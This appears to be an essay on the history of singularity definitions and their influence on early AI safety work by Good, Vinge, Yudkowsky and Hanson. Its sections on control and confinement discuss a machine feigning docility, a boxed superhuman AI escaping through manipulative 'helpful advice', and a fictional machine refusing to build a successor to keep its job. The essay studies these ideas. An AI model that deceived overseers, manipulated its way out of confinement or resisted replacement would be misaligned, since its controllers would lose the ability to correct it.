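# How Definitions of the Singularity Shaped Early AI Alignment Research

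## The meanings of "singularity" and how to test their influence

The technological singularity is a break in history that some writers expect technology to cause. They disagree about whether it is a long acceleration of invention, the arrival of a mind cleverer than any human, or the moment when machines start to improve themselves. Between 1965 and about 2014, people who held one of these views drew up early plans for building such machines and keeping them safe. The safety work later became known as alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Enough papers, mailing lists and institute records survive to test whether the definition a person started from decided the work they went on to do.

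The use of the word that later writers cite as the earliest is second-hand. It appears in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about how technology kept advancing faster. This seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam does not record which of the two chose the word. The remark follows a passage on von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. It concerns progress in general and does not mention machine minds, although the same obituary describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata.

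The fear of machines that outthink people has a separate and older history. Anders Sandberg's *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (2011) finds it in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined that fear to Ulam's word, knowingly changing its meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress", whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He later explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity breaks down, and in physics a place where the rules change and whatever lies beyond is harder to know. Nothing has to become infinite, he noted in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005).

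By 1998 the ambiguity was frustrating the people most interested in the singularity. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and two weeks of open debate followed on the email list of the Extropians, a movement that wanted technology to carry people past their biological limits. Hanson complained there that many people saw a big, fast change coming but "few seem to agree on what that is". Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible within some years and that progress under it would be harder to understand than any past advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), a self-taught AI theorist, thought Vinge was right but "too abstract to be analyzed", and in *Singularity* he wanted people to argue about the design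 of a specific AI instead.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Nine years later Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools of thought and gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one. He was not neutral, since he listed himself among the advocates of the intelligence explosion, but his division remains the clearest.

The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technological change speeds up because new technology helps people develop more technology, whereas people expect the future to bring about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who published dated forecasts.

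The event horizon school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Yudkowsky names Vinge as the school's advocate. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, that technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after the first such mind is absolutely unpredictable. By analogy, a person would have to play chess at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move. The analogy does not fully support the strong claim, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still safely predict who will win.

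The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. The core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that makes minds smarter helps them build better means of making minds smarter. The strong claim is that this process resembles a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to a total of ten and the process stops, but if it is 1.1, the process grows until it meets a physical limit. In the strong version, research also proceeds at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, and the result is superintelligence, a mind far better than any human at all intellectual work.

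The argument does not require the improving mind to be a machine. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a group of people with brain–computer interfaces who design the next generation of interfaces. LessWrong, an online forum that became a main meeting place for people worried about AI, also allows for non-machine minds in its reference entry on the singularity. The entry adds that the forum broadly focuses on the intelligence explosion reading of the term.

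The three core claims support one another. Acceleration brings the tools for improving intelligence sooner, and improved intelligence makes the future stranger and produces more technology, which is further acceleration. The strong claims conflict, as Yudkowsky shows with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Extending that curve to 2099, well past the expected arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong event horizon claim because it predicts what minds smarter than the forecaster will achieve. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because human engineers set the historical pace of Moore's law and there is no reason for that pace to hold once much faster minds do the engineering.

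The roboticist Hans Moravec described this break in the curve with a small model, one of many that Sandberg reviewed in *An overview of models of technological singularity* in 2010. In the model, X is the world's stock of knowledge, V is the speed of computers, and V = e^X. If a fixed number of people do all the research unaided, knowledge grows at a constant rate, so X = t and V = e^t, which is the ordinary exponential growth of Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows at the rate V. Starting from V = 1, the solution is V = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If speeds had been doubling every two years, V becomes infinite about 2.9 years after computers take over the research. Human engineers would have less than tripled the speed in that time.

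Moravec thought V = e^X far too optimistic, but found that a variety of weaker assumptions also led to infinity in a finite time. The result still depends on the details. If knowledge grows at the rate (1 + log X)X, it rises very steeply but stays finite at every date, whereas if the logarithm is squared, it again reaches infinity in a finite time. In a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, the timing depends on spending. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, then faster as machines enlarge the research community. The curve goes vertical in under five years at one level of spending on AI, and in about 21 years at a hundredth of that level. Sandberg interprets these infinities as the point where a model stops applying and something it left out takes over, not as forecasts.

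### Definitions outside the three schools

Three groupings do not exhaust the word. Sandberg, who credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noting the same three in 1998, lists nine meanings. The six that Yudkowsky's schools do not name are:

- self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the making of better tools, with or without smarter minds;
- the emergence of superintelligence, whatever the route or speed;
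- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, such as the succession of humanity by posthuman or artificial minds;
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection brings rising returns and rising instability until a crisis changes the dynamics;
- an inflexion point, the middle of an S-shaped curve, where progress is at its fastest and begins to slow;
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few people, if any, think plausible.

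Even a single organisation could use more than one of these meanings. Sandberg takes the "emergence of superintelligence" from the website of the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to found, but lists Yudkowsky under the intelligence explosion. The website's definition does not require a feedback loop, since one smarter-than-human mind that never improved itself would satisfy it. Sandberg adds that writers also differ over whether the change is local (one machine or a small group pulls ahead) or global (the whole economy moves), whether it takes hours or centuries, and whether "singularity" refers to a moment, a process or a long historical trend.

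People also often use "singularity" to mean humans merging with machines, or machines taking control of the future against human wishes. Neither meaning has its own entry in Sandberg's list, though the phase transition comes close to both. These meanings describe outcomes, while the three schools describe processes, and the same process can lead to either outcome. An intelligence explosion might end in merger if it runs through brain implants, or in takeover if it runs through a separate machine with its own goals. Two researchers can therefore agree about the process and still prepare for different outcomes.

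### The institutes

Five organisations recur in the history, and their dates help to fix who could have influenced whom.

- 1986: Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, founded the Foresight Institute.
- 1990: Max More and Tom Bell formed the Extropy Institute, which ran the Extropians' email list. Extropy Institute's *Next Steps* announced its closure under a plan of 2006.
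- 2000: Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.
- 2005: Bostrom established the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg also worked. The university's philosophy faculty declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, as 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* (2024) reported.
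- 2008: Singularity University began in California, a date given in *Transhumanism as the dominant ideology of the fourth industrial revolution* (2022).

In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the Singularity Institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name "to avoid brand confusion". It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013).

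### Three tests of influence

There is some reason to expect that how people picture the future influences what they work on. The historian Apolline Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. Taillandier found three pictures of a posthuman future, each with its own idea of who or what makes history: free individuals who remake themselves, markets that organise scattered knowledge, or the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long run. People who disagree about what drives history will probably also disagree about where to intervene. This does not yet show that a definition set a research agenda, but three tests can help assess whether one did.

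*Does a text derive its task from its definition?* A text passes this test if the task it recommends no longer follows once the definition is removed. A bare definition seldom supports a task. Yudkowsky dismissed the inflexion point because it named a moment and drew no consequences from it. The task usually depends on the claims attached to a definition. For example, someone who expects machines to redesign themselves beyond human reach has a reason to care about the design of the first one, since nobody may be able to correct its successors. The strong event horizon claim provides no such reason, because anyone who accepts it cannot know whether any design would make the outcome better or worse. Passing this test shows only that the text contains an argument from definition to task, since an author who already wanted to build an AI could have looked for a definition that made the project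 urgent.

One test is whether an author's or institute's research task changed after its definition of the singularity changed. If the task changed first, the definition was revised to fit it. If the task changed while the definition stayed the same, the cause was something else, such as a new argument, a new colleague or a new source of money. A change of name is poor evidence of a change in definition. The Singularity Institute dropped "singularity" from its name because of a deal over a conference, so the new name alone is not evidence of what its staff believed.

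Another test is whether contemporaries who defined the singularity differently also chose different work. The Extropians' list is useful here because its members read the same essays and argued with one another in the same weeks. If people with different definitions chose the same work, the definitions mattered little. If they chose different work, the definitions may have mattered, but so may their training. Hanson was an economist and Yudkowsky wanted to design an AI, so they might well have chosen different work even if they had agreed on the definition. A difference in work is stronger evidence when the people had the same skills and opportunities.

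## Good, 1965: build the ultraintelligent machine early

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, starts from this claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." On this view the danger lies in delay. Most of the paper's nearly sixty pages are about how to build the machine, but later writers usually quote only the paragraph that introduces the intelligence explosion.

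Good barely defends his first sentence. A few pages later he writes that the machine would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", and that machines might solve problems created by "microbes and men" as well as the social problems the machines themselves would create. He never names the threat to survival. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat suggests the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, which is a plausible reading. Barrat also points out that Good had already seen computing machines help defeat Germany.

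### The explosion argument

Good's reasoning has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

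The third step is partly reasonable. People will have designed the first machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. But Good gives no reason to think that each improvement will be as large as the last. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over this question in 2008.

Good's definition starts with a machine already far above any human, and his argument is weaker on how to get there from a machine that merely equals one. He addresses this only in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that engineers who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost, a figure he does not argue for.

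His other writing suggests why a doubling seemed enough. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) observed that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million passed in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would cost many times more, but a "further small percentage increase in cost" would then reach "the baby Newton and better". In 1965 he likewise expected matching an ape to be most of the struggle. If difficulty is roughly proportional to evolutionary time, all human intelligence falls in a narrow band, and getting a machine from the bottom to the top costs little extra.

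That might justify the move from an ordinary person to Newton, but it tells us little about the move from Newton to a machine that far surpasses everyone, because evolution has not made that move and so gives no indication of how difficult it would be. Good also mentions facts that count against his argument. Whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and he joked that some whales may be ultraintelligent. He guessed that a well-designed machine with a billion components might do as well as a careless one with ten trillion. If design matters that much, doubling the number of components may achieve very little. In a 1962 footnote he considered whether brains above a certain size become impossible to organise, like countries or businesses that have grown too large, though he preferred other explanations for the limits of human intelligence. If machines did reach a limit, he thought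 the intelligence explosion might have to come from "specially bred men and women" instead.

Good also discusses a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. His remedy is for the machine to improve itself gradually "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". He treats the machine's selfishness as a possible obstacle to the explosion, but does not consider what a selfish machine might do to people after improving itself.

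### What the machine would be worth

Because the first machine would be so expensive, Good tried to work out how much it would be sensible to spend. He used as his unit the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, which C. F. Carter had estimated in a paper on economic growth at no less than £100 billion (£10^11). Good thought it "might not be extravagant" to value an ultraintelligent machine at a megakeynes, a million times as much, or £10^17. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes, or £100 million, and even that might be hard to raise "without first building the machine". Simulating every neuron in a brain at ten dollars each would cost about $100 billion, several hundred times more than he expected to get.

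The project breaks even when the chance of success, p, multiplied by the prize equals the cost:

p × 10^6 keynes = 10^-3 keynes, so p = 10^-9.

A one-in-a-billion chance of success would therefore be enough to justify the cost. The online copy of the paper prints Good's own figure as "108", with a transcriber's note to check the superscript. Since 10^8 cannot be a probability, he most likely wrote 10^-8, or one in a hundred million. The expected return would then be a hundredth of a keynes, ten times the cost. He may have wanted a margin or made a mistake, but on either figure the machine looks worth building even if success is very unlikely.

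Good leaves out of his calculation the possibility that a working machine would do harm, although he acknowledges it in the text. In the sentence where he values the machine at a megakeynes, he remarks that "the sign is uncertain", and he goes on to mention that the human race might become redundant. Suppose a finished machine has a probability q of being worth V and otherwise does damage of the same size. The expected return is then pV(2q − 1). If q is 0.6, the break-even chance of success rises only to five in a billion. If q is 0.5 or below, no chance of success can justify any expense. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.7 doubles the expected return, just as doubling the machine's chance of working would. Good's method could therefore have supported spending heavily on making the outcome favourable.

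He also asks whether the machine itself could feel pain, "especially if it contains chemical artificial neurons", and whether its owners should dismantle it once it becomes obsolete. Later in the paper, he discusses a theory that links consciousness to a central region deep in the brain, and infers that lower animals can feel real pain. He then proposes a similar central region for his artificial network. He does not connect this discussion to his earlier question about machine pain, but it makes that question more pressing.

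### Control as a proviso

The famous paragraph ends with the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good adds that people seldom make this point outside science fiction, then leaves the subject. He repeats the prediction in his conclusions, calling the machine the last invention "that man need make", but omits the proviso.

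The condition is demanding because people would have to ask the machine how to control it, and they could trust its answer only if it were already docile. Docility is most of what they wanted control to achieve. Good does not explain how to make a machine docile or how to tell a docile machine from one that is pretending to be.

Good had been more specific in earlier work. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, wrote that an explosion could lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This requirement about goals is closer to later alignment research than anything in the 1965 paper. In the 1962 chapter, Good expected "properly 'motivated'" machines to give useful political and economic advice. He wanted there eventually to be only one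 such oracle, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines could not come into conflict. He presumed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join together. He guessed the date would be 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

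Good's explosion argument stayed much the same over these years, but he changed his safeguard from the right goals to international ownership and then to docility. His definition therefore did not determine what he thought would keep people safe. He turned none of the three safeguards into a research problem, and Vinge later complained that Good had not followed his argument to its most disturbing consequences.

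### The research Good proposed

Good had a detailed research programme focused on the brain. He expected the first machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, because he doubted that a conventional computer could search its memory fast enough. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, and a computer is slow to work through long lists of associations, whereas a brain searches in parallel. He imagined artificial neurons linked by tiny radio transmitters and receivers, where the accuracy of the tuning would serve as the strength of each connection.

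The design followed the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a word or idea corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that are active together for about half a second. Good added "subassemblies", smaller and more densely connected groups that typically stay active for ten seconds after the assembly breaks up. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies, so the subassemblies still active from recent thoughts help select the next one. Good used this to explain how someone with only one assembly for each of the ten digits can recite hundreds of digits of pi. As long as no run of six digits occurs twice, the subassemblies still active from the last six are enough to determine the next digit.

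He treated recall as a problem in statistics. A person trying to remember a name has several clues, much as a library user has several index terms. If D is the memory and W1 to Wm are independent clues, then

log P(D | W1, …, Wm) = log P(D) + I(D : W1) + … + I(D : Wm),

where I(D : W) is the logarithm of the factor by which the clue W multiplies the probability of D. Real clues overlap, so the full formula needs further terms for pairs, triples and larger groups. Good suggested that the brain stores these terms in the subassemblies that several assemblies share.

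Good included meaning in the programme because it would reduce the machine's cost. If each proposition can be expressed in a hundred ways, a machine that stores propositions by meaning needs a hundredth as many entries as one that stores every wording, and a ten-thousandth as many associations between pairs of entries. Good did not think engineers would have to solve the philosophical problems of meaning first, because the network could learn from a teacher as a child does, through positive and negative reinforcement. He recommended giving it artificial limbs and senses to make the teaching easier. Each artificial synapse would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger after a successful use and one step weaker after a period of disuse.

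In 1965 Good discusses reinforcement only as a way to make the machine learn, though it might also have given a machine "the aim of serving human beings". The only control mechanism he describes in any detail is internal to the machine. A central region sends out more inhibition as activity in the network rises, which stops a single assembly from setting off the whole "cerebral atomic reactor", as he calls it.

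Good's definition of ultraintelligence explains only part of this programme. The prospect of an explosion makes the machine important, but his case for building it early also depends on his belief that it will rescue people. The explosion argument also gives no reason to prefer neural networks over other designs. Barrat cites a 1996 interview in which Good said that studying neural networks had moved him to write the paper. The idea of an explosion was older than this may suggest, since Good cites a book review he published in 1951 as an earlier statement of it. He seems to have combined two existing interests, and the prospect of an explosion made the work on networks urgent.

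### From "survival" to "extinction"

Late in life Good apparently changed his mind about the outcome. According to Barrat, when Good received the Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he submitted a short third-person biography that nobody read aloud at the ceremony. In it he recalled the opening sentence of his paper, which he said he wrote "during the Cold War", and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

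The story depends on a single document, which Good's long-time assistant Leslie Pendleton copied for Barrat. The IEEE Computer Society's profile of Good confirms the award. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Jack Good* reproduces parts of his acceptance speech, but they concern chess and circuits in the brain. Virginia Tech, where Good had taught, reissued the paper as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2005) with the word "survival" unchanged. The unchanged wording is weak evidence against a change of mind, since reprints normally keep the original text.

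Barrat gets some facts about Good's life wrong. He gives Good's birth year as 1915, which contradicts his statement that Good died in 2009 at 92. He also says IBM asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network, in 1960, a year after Good's IBM report on the subject. But these are errors in background facts, whereas the passage about extinction is a direct quotation from a document that Barrat says he held. The passage is probably genuine, though its exact wording may not be reliable.

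If the quoted passage is genuine, Good reversed his forecast but, as far as it shows, kept his definition of the machine. He had retired by then, so he had no research programme for the reversal to change. His view of rivalry between nations had changed. In 1962 he expected American and Russian machines to settle that rivalry by merging, but in 1998 he thought the rivalry would stop people from keeping the machines under control.

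## Vinge, 1993: an unpredictable future and amplified people

By 1998 Good suspected that rivalry between nations would stop people from controlling the machines. Vinge had made rivalry central to his argument five years earlier. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine as his first use of the singularity in print, but he gave the full argument in a paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In the abstract, he asked whether people can avoid the singularity and, if not, whether they can guide events to survive it. He answered no to the first question and was much less sure about the second.

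### The event and its date

Vinge defined the singularity as the creation, by technology, of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He thought this could happen in four ways:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network and its users "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- People and computers become so closely connected that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
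- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Good had defined only a machine. Vinge's definition is wider, and in three of his four routes people are part of the superhuman being.

The first three routes depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge expected the event within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He still thought this range reasonable in notes he added to the essay in 2003, and he kept it in a talk at an AI conference (Vinge, 2010).

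Vinge expected rapid change after the first superhuman mind because of an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds that run such experiments even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. The analogy gives a reason to expect faster progress, but no estimate of how much faster it would be or how soon it would begin.

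Vinge also considered how he might be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a few suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed. If so, the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. By 2003 he thought software was the more serious obstacle. He proposed a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubles every two years, software's effectiveness then increases by a fixed amount every two years.

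Murphy's Counterpoint would weaken an explosion without preventing acceleration. In Moravec's model, computer speed V = e^X grows with knowledge X, and it reaches infinity in a finite time because computers do research at the rate V. If research instead proceeds at the rate log V, as Murphy's Counterpoint suggests, knowledge grows at the rate X, because log V = X, and so X = X₀e^t. Speed still rises enormously, but it is finite at every date. To get stagnation, Vinge needed to assume further, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), that repeated software failures would reduce the demand for faster chips, so manufacturers would stop improving them.

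### Competition and confinement

Vinge argued that the singularity will happen if it can. In his view, every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so anyone who forbids an advance only ensures that someone else makes it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

But Vinge also believed that nobody could control the result, so a government that agreed with him would see no military advantage in building a superhuman machine first. His argument works better for the intermediate steps, each of which is useful and fairly safe for whoever takes it. Governments might then come close to building a superhuman machine without ever having decided to build one. Vinge does not consider whether they could agree to stop just before that point and monitor one another.

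Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, had proposed confining superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought this was impractical. He imagined a prisoner locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom.

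The difference in speed gives the prisoner time to plan, but it does not force the masters to act. They can spend a week on each message, reject advice they do not understand, or ask only for things they can check, such as a mathematical proof. The prisoner could think for about 19,000 years during that week and still have to wait for their decision. Vinge's argument is more convincing when we consider that people build such a machine because they want its help. Confinement protects them less as they follow more of its advice without understanding it.

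He made a similar argument about rules built into the machine's mind, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than unrestricted ones, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. This argument holds only if safety rules greatly reduce ability and rivals are close behind. A developer with a two-year lead could accept a restriction that delays its work by six months and still be ahead.

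The argument also assumes that the rules stop the machine from doing something it would otherwise do. A machine that already shared its makers' goals would need fewer rules. Vinge came close to this idea when he called Asimov's dream of "a willing slave" wonderful, and when he suggested that a creature designed from scratch might be more benign than one descended from fighting animals. But he proposed no research on how to design such a creature's motives.

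Vinge called the fast-thinking prisoner an example of "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality running much faster. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would be about 57,000 years of thought at the prisoner's speed. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of living as a dog, would ever arrive at a human insight.

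Vinge could say little about what strongly superhuman minds would be like, but he expected them to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech. He also expected them to copy and merge parts of themselves, so that a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem. He doubted that ideas of good and evil would fit the new era, because he thought they depend on separate and stable minds. He still considered some outcomes bad. Humanity might become extinct, or minds much like ours might survive only as components of larger ones, so single-mindedly dedicated that a person like that would be put in a mental hospital today.

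### Intelligence amplification

Vinge rejected prevention and confinement, but he hoped that people could still influence how the singularity began. He compared it to an avalanche that a small nudge could set off, and admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. He proposed intelligence amplification, making people more capable through computers, networks, brain interfaces or biology. He thought this was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings. He did not want less AI research, but he wanted people to see that work on networks and interfaces could be just as profound.

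The essay lists projects that take on "special significance" from this point of view:

- *Chess teams.* Programs could already beat almost all human players, and Vinge wanted tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. He hoped this would encourage work on amplification, as letting computers compete had encouraged work on chess programs. In 2003 he noted that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had since developed matches between computer-assisted players, and that Good had suggested human–computer teams in his 1965 paper.
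- *Group decision tools.* Local computer networks could make a team more effective than any of its members. Vinge imagined "Rules of Order" for such teams, with software that kept meetings focused and separated members' expertise from their egos. In politics, he warned, the same software would simply strengthen whoever made the rules.
- *Two-way decision support.* Programs that advise people should also accept guidance from them, instead of acting like oracles.
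- *Brain interfaces.* A link carrying only 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Companies now test brain implants in people.
- *Animal embryos.* Researchers could connect simulated neural structures to a brain while it was still developing, which might eventually produce animals with new senses and unusual intellectual abilities.

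He thought the internet was advancing fastest of all and might bring about the singularity before anything else on the list.

These projects follow from Vinge's broad definition of the singularity, which includes amplified people. If only a machine could bring about the singularity, chess teams and meeting software would lose most of their special significance. The case for amplification does not depend on his claim that the future is unpredictable. The broad definition may reflect an older interest. The reading list for Vinge (2005) includes his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, which he published in 1966, seventeen years before the *Omni* piece. Vinge acknowledged that thousands of people were already doing amplification research for other reasons, so he was largely offering a new reason to value existing work.

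Vinge had hoped to find a clearly safer approach but concluded that he had not. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People also carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly. He was sure only that people should consider the proposals, which might give them more options.

### The 1998 discussion

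Hanson tried to get this argument examined properly, starting with thirteen written comments of up to 1,500 words each. Good, Drexler and Moravec were also invited but did not comment, so the discussion did not include a defense of confinement from Drexler.

In his replies, Vinge kept only two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that progress under it would be harder to understand. He left out the window of 2005 to 2030 and the speed of the change, and he softened "unknowable", which had drawn the most criticism. Hanson had argued that any mind with a human level of understanding could grasp higher ones in a general way, if perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he could now imagine a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but whose intuition was extraordinarily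 good.

On 7 September Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied on this point and that the central issue was now timing. He said most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might appear sometime in the next billion years and create a world that is hard to imagine. Vinge expected it within decades, and expected the transformation to follow within a few years. Hanson called this a radical claim that few people endorsed, and said Vinge had offered no analysis to support it.

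Hanson could find only the evolutionary analogy, which he took to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up. He objected that growth had accelerated greatly from a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, even though human brains ran at the same speed. He added that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of growth.

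These facts are strong evidence against a simple link between processor speed and growth, but weaker evidence against Vinge's view. Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that computers might still supply too small a share of the world's thinking to matter, and that there could be a threshold. Hanson answered that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and grew at its usual rate, the economy might double only every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards but much slower than the transformation Vinge described. Vinge could have been right about a threshold, but he needed to explain where it was and why growth beyond it would be so much faster.

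Four days later Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what the discussion was for. Hanson wanted Vinge to defend his claims or, failing that, wanted a consensus that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis. He had asked about Vinge's concept in particular, to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity", which he described as a real event that happens to a civilisation and that Vinge had noticed rather than invented.

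Yudkowsky had a point, since Vinge's failure to defend an essay does not affect what will happen. He wanted to analyse a "seed AI", a program that starts below human level and rewrites itself to become more intelligent. He also listed six matters on which the outcome depended, including the progress of computing, the behaviour of seed AIs and the effects of enhancing human brains, and people can investigate these. But he also claimed that any flaw in his own model would probably apply to every version of the singularity. That contradicts his admission, in the same message, that his model would be "totally irrelevant" if the singularity came through enhanced brains. We can learn only a little about other routes to the singularity from an argument about one of them, and Hanson was trying to avoid confusing them.

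The exchange also shows that Vinge's definition was only loosely connected to his agenda. Yudkowsky said that his concept included everything in Vinge's (unknowability, greater-than-human intelligence and changes in the basic rules) and added positive feedback. Yet while Vinge recommended amplifying people, Yudkowsky wanted to write a seed AI. *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky's longer case for that approach, began as a response to this discussion.

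### From "cannot predict" to "cannot prepare"

Vinge sometimes said that nobody can prepare for the singularity because nobody can predict what follows it. In his 2007 talk, he compared people imagining events after the singularity to a flatworm imagining opera, and said this unpredictability made long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition".

The inference is valid if the unpredictability is total, because then no action seems more likely than another to lead to a good outcome. Bostrom made much the same point in his 1998 comment. He argued for keeping unpredictability out of the definition because people who believed the singularity was unpredictable would have no reason to try to make it go well.

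People can prepare without a detailed forecast if they can judge which actions make a good outcome more likely. We might be unable to imagine daily life among superhuman minds and still think that people are more likely to survive if those minds care about them. Vinge made such judgements throughout his work. He predicted that a confined machine would escape, and he thought an arms race was an especially dangerous way for the Singularity to begin. When Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped clever people from thinking, Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans and that, if the change came slowly, "it is a matter of life and death that we do so".

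His avalanche comparison raises a more serious problem, which is that people's actions before the singularity may matter enormously even though nobody can tell which actions help. In that case, people have no reason to prefer one nudge to another, but they have good reason to find out more, gain time and avoid irreversible steps. In 2010 Vinge said that people knew no more than before about the world after the singularity, but that the run-up to it was a more tractable question. Some of the work on the run-up later became mathematical, when researchers asked how an agent could trust a smarter successor without predicting each of its actions.

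Vinge also kept recommending intelligence amplification as his claim about unpredictability changed. He softened "unknowable" in 1998 but had returned to the comparison with flatworms and opera by 2007. This suggests that the unpredictability had little influence on what he wanted people to do.

### Soft and hard takeoffs

Vinge came to think that the value of planning depended on how long the transition took. In his 2005 talk, he defined a soft takeoff as a transition that takes years, perhaps with no agreed beginning or end. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. His 2003 notes had given a few hundred hours for a hard takeoff and decades, perhaps more than a century, for a soft one. A six-month transition fits neither set of definitions. It would probably leave time for some emergency decisions but very little research.

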